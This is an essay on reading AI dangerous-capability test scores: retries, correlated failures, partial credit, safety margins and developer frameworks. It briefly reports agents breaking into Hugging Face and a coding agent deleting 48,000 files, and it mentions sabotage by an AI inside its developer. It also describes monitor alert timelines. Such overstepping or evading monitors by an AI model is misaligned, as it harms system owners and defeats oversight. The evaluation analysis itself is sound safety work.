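Suppose an agent completes the first 31 steps of a 32-step attack in every run but never completes the last one. Its partial credit is 97% and its full-completion rate is zero. If the last step requires a skill that almost nobody has, the 97% overstates the danger. But if any competent technician could do that step, the zero understates it, because a technician working with the agent would succeed every time. A tester therefore can't interpret either score without knowing what the attacker can do.

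In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did better than those without it on nearly all the smaller steps, but no more of them completed the whole workflow. Giving partial credit for such steps could therefore cause a false alarm.

A single weak step can make an agent's low success rate falsely reassuring. An agent with 99% accuracy on each of 31 steps in an attack and 5% on the one remaining step completes the attack in about 4% of runs. If a person takes over the weak step and always gets it right, the rate rises to 73%.

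Better tools can have a similar effect. According to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026), some of Anthropic's 2024 tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers, though Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to improve its performance. OpenAI therefore tests with the best available software and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

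### A hundred attempts at 3% each

An attacker who can retry doesn't need a reliable agent. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.03)^{100} \approx 95\%.$$

The attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. A tester who makes only ten runs has a 74% chance of seeing no successes and might report that the model cannot complete the attack. AISI's runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network had a median cost of $168, and at that price 100 attempts would cost about $17,000.

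The 95% depends on the attacker being free to fail. Let $d$ be the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign, for example because the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. If $p$ is the chance of success per attempt and the attacker keeps going until success or discovery, the chance of success is

$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}.$$

When both chances are small, this is close to $p/(p+d)$. If an attacker is as likely to succeed on an attempt as to be caught after a failure, it eventually succeeds about half the time, however low both chances are. Better detection can protect a target even if the model's success rate per attempt stays the same.

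| Conditions, with an average success rate of 3% | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 3% |
| 100 independent attempts, failures have no consequences | 95% |
| Up to 100 attempts, each failure has a 1% chance of ending the campaign | 74% |
| Up to 100 attempts, each failure has a 10% chance of ending it | 24% |
| Up to 100 attempts, each failure has a 50% chance of ending it | 6% |
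| 100 attempts at one target, where the agent has a 30% chance against one target in ten and none against the others | 10% |
| 100 attempts at one target, where the agent always beats 3% of targets and never beats the others | 3% |

In the last two rows, failures are correlated, so repeating the attack on the same target adds little to the chance of success. The correlation protects a particular company much more than it protects the public. An attacker who tries 100 different targets once each still has a 95% chance of at least one success. Correlation would protect everybody only if the agent lacked some ability that every target required.

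Failures on real cyber tasks can be strongly correlated. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved 96% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

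Retries eliminated 29% of Sol's failures and 93% of Astra's. This difference is a reason to measure the benefit of retries again for each new model, although two models on one benchmark don't establish a trend. A developer who assumed Astra would gain as little as Sol would have underestimated what a persistent attacker could do with Astra.

### Which dangerous uses forgive failure

How much comfort a low success rate gives depends on the use. This is a rough sorting, and particular cases will differ:

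| Use | Is partial success useful? | Can the attacker try again? | Which step is unforgiving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into any poorly defended company | Often, since stolen passwords have value | Yes, at the next company | Usually none |
| Finding an unknown software flaw | Sometimes, and one good flaw may be enough | Yes, on a private copy | Usually none until someone uses the flaw |
| Breaking into one well-defended organisation | Sometimes | Until the defenders respond | Any action that raises an alarm |
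| Making and using a biological weapon | Rarely | During preparation, at a cost in time and materials | Any action that alerts the authorities, and the release |
| Changing many people's beliefs | Yes | Yes, with other people or messages | Usually none |
| Sabotage by an AI inside its own developer | Sometimes | Until somebody notices | Any action that exposes the sabotage |

A full-completion rate of 3% means little in the first two rows and much more in the third. Biological weapons are harder to place because much of the preparation can tolerate mistakes, but the last stage can't. A single end-to-end success rate doesn't show this difference, so testers would need to report a success rate for each stage.

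The number of attackers also matters, even when each gets only one attempt. If 100 groups each have an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 95%. Estimating the danger therefore requires a guess at how many people would try, which can't come from testing the model.

One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger closely is that the harm is immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy it. This criterion concerns whether victims can repair the harm after an attack succeeds, not whether the attacker can fix mistakes and retry before then. A danger is worst when the harm is irreversible and the attacker can correct every mistake along the way.

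### AI research can pay despite many failures

An AI that speeds up AI research could help AI systems reach every other danger threshold sooner, even if it failed most of the time. Many experiments run by human researchers also fail, and researchers can run an experiment in isolation, give it a fixed budget and stop it when it goes wrong.

Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments, and 2% of them each find an improvement that makes training 0.5% more efficient. If the 20 improvements combine, training becomes about 10% more efficient, even though 98% of the experiments failed. The agent's low success rate would therefore do little to ease concerns about rapid progress.

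The main objection is that important research requires discoveries that build on each other, as well as many independent attempts. If a result requires five discoveries in a row, each with a 20% chance, an agent that learns only at the end whether it was right will succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. With a reliable check after each discovery, it needs only 25 tries on average. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well the agent can check intermediate results. It is easy to verify that a program runs faster, but testing whether a method will still work in a model a hundred times larger may require an experiment that only a few companies can afford. The largest training runs are also too expensive to repeat freely, so research as a whole tolerates fewer errors than its small experiments do.

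Thresholds based on the pace of research don't require choosing a success rate. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling here means two years' normal progress in one, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. An agent that fails often but succeeds at a few valuable tasks could meet the second condition long before the first.

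But results of this kind can arrive too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI defines its Critical level for self-improvement partly by such a result, which is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is much harder to define. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that its models had reached its earlier threshold for AI research was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

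### An AI entrusted with critical work

The calculation showing that an attacker can be dangerous with a 3% success rate also applies to the failures of an agent doing useful work. An agent that succeeds on 97% of tasks has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent tasks, so a 97% success rate can be too low to trust it.

A high score on error-tolerant tasks is therefore a poor reason to put an agent in charge of something that must not fail. This is already a practical issue for AI developers. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models to soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. A model that finds nine in ten flaws is a great help to a security team, but if it replaces the team, an intruder may be able to get in through a single flaw it missed.

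One of Anthropic's thresholds accounts for this by covering AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without improving the model's abilities.

Developers can also change the work so that one failure matters less. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI redesigned its research systems so that breaking into one component should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also added monitors that examine the models' activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary,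 staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

That may be fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes many hours, but it would not have helped in the alleged accident in which a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Actions like that have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### Partial scores as warnings, full runs as confirmation

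OpenAI and Google DeepMind both test in stages. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level.

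This order makes sense if the first stage gives partial credit. A strict score can stay at zero until shortly before a model becomes dangerous. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may conclude that no further action is needed if the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds. A strict score in the first stage could therefore prevent the deeper tests from taking place.

Partial credit works best as a warning when it covers the hard steps. An agent may fail before it reaches the later steps of a task, so testers should start some runs from saved copies in which the earlier steps are already done. An agent that can do every step when started from such a copy probably lacks only reliability, which retries can partly make up for. An agent that always fails at the same step lacks an ability, and testers should then ask whether a person could supply it.

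Full runs are better at confirming danger than at ruling it out. A single complete attack proves that the attack is possible under the test conditions. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and at that rate another ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Full runs can also be slow. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appeared. A developer who waits for confirmation before adding any safeguards could leave a dangerous model in use for months.

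### Margins that match the pace of progress

A model that is safe on the day of a test may not stay far below the threshold until the next one. In the formula for chains of equal steps, multiplying an agent's horizon by $g$ changes its full-completion rate from $F$ to

$$F^{1/g}, \qquad g = 2^{t/T},$$

where $t$ is the time between tests and $T$ is the doubling time of the horizon. Here is what can happen between two tests six months apart:

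| Full-completion rate at the first test | Six months later, horizons doubling every 7 months | Six months later, horizons doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% |
| 1% | 8% | 23% |
| 3% | 14% | 33% |

To be confident that the completion rate will still be below 3% after six months of the faster growth, a tester would need to show that it is now below about one in 68,000. Nobody can measure a rate that low with complete runs. On a 32-step chain, an agent with that rate gets through between two and three steps on average, compared with about eight for an agent with a 3% rate. Partial credit can easily distinguish these two agents, which is the best argument for basing margins on it.

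But a developer who raised the alarm over every agent that completes three of 32 steps would often be wrong. Testing more often is more practical. With a month between tests, the current success rate only has to be below about 1.4%, which a few hundred runs could show. These figures assume that the steps are equally hard and the trend is steady. A newly acquired ability could take an agent from zero to near-certain success much faster.

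In principle, Google DeepMind ties its margin to the pace of progress. Its alert thresholds should flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next assessment, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. It can also move an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk remains acceptable. This is a sensible response to a false alarm, but it could also be used to postpone action. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

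Anthropic's experience suggests that numerical margins are hard to use. Its first policy required a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in effective scale between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testing had produced worse results. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Since 2026, the company has promised a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or pose significantly greater risks. At the recent pace of progress, those extra analyses matter more than the regular schedule.

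### What a test report should state

Readers can't convert a score into an attacker's chance of success without knowing how the test treated failures. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on its complete attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks in another suite at least once. An agent with a 21% chance of success per attempt would typically solve about that many if it had ten independent attempts at each task. Evaluators should therefore give the number of attempts next to any "at least once" figure.

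Reports should also state what an agent could repair during a run, how much time and computing power it had, what happened when it failed and what help people gave. AISI reported most of this for Claude Mythos Preview, so readers can see that the 30% full-completion rate applies to an attacker who faces little resistance.

Anthropic's risk reports must include test results and the reasoning behind its decisions, but the policy does not explicitly require them to state attempts, retries or penalties. Adding that requirement would take little effort. Some details could help attackers, and Anthropic reserves the right to withhold information for public safety, but outside reviewers could still see the full version. Anthropic requires an outside review only if a report covers a model above its AI research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that oversees the company asks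 for one.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI faced this decision with its unreleased model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Two days later, *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections against misuse.

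If OpenAI had waited for the full evaluation, it would have lost 25 days of extra protection. But its precautions, prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in, included stopping one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and putting its largest planned run of that type on hold. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

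Astra also may not have met the threshold as written. The framework requires attacks on hardened systems "without human intervention", while the September announcement describes a model that can work "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access, which allows more human help. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra had a 39% success rate on the hard challenges and solved none of the elite ones. OpenAI had more evidence than it published, so this doesn't show that its decision was wrong, but such a decision can depend heavily on how a few undefined words are interpreted.

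Weak evidence can be enough to justify safeguards. OpenAI counts damage of hundreds of billions of dollars as severe harm. Suppose that safeguards cost $1 billion and would halve the probability of an attack that would do $200 billion of damage. They are worth the money if the attack has more than a 1% chance of happening without them. At such stakes, a developer can justify safeguards without knowing whether the model succeeds in 3% or 30% of attempts.

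The same calculation shows when precaution becomes wasteful. If attackers could switch to an equally capable model from another company, the safeguards might reduce the probability of an attack by only a twentieth, and the break-even point would rise to 10%. Restrictions can also prevent defenders from using a model to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. If every new model triggers an alarm because nobody can rule out danger, staff and governments may stop taking the alarms seriously.

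It therefore makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a high partial score, a developer can add monitoring, restrict access and test more often, then reverse these steps if the full tests are reassuring. Stopping development or withholding a model from everyone requires stronger evidence, such as the model completing attacks under realistic conditions, or signs that it would with retries and modest human help. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) requires particular caution, because the developer can't take them back if later tests reveal a danger.

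Common rules would put developers that act early at less of a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not yet specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass.
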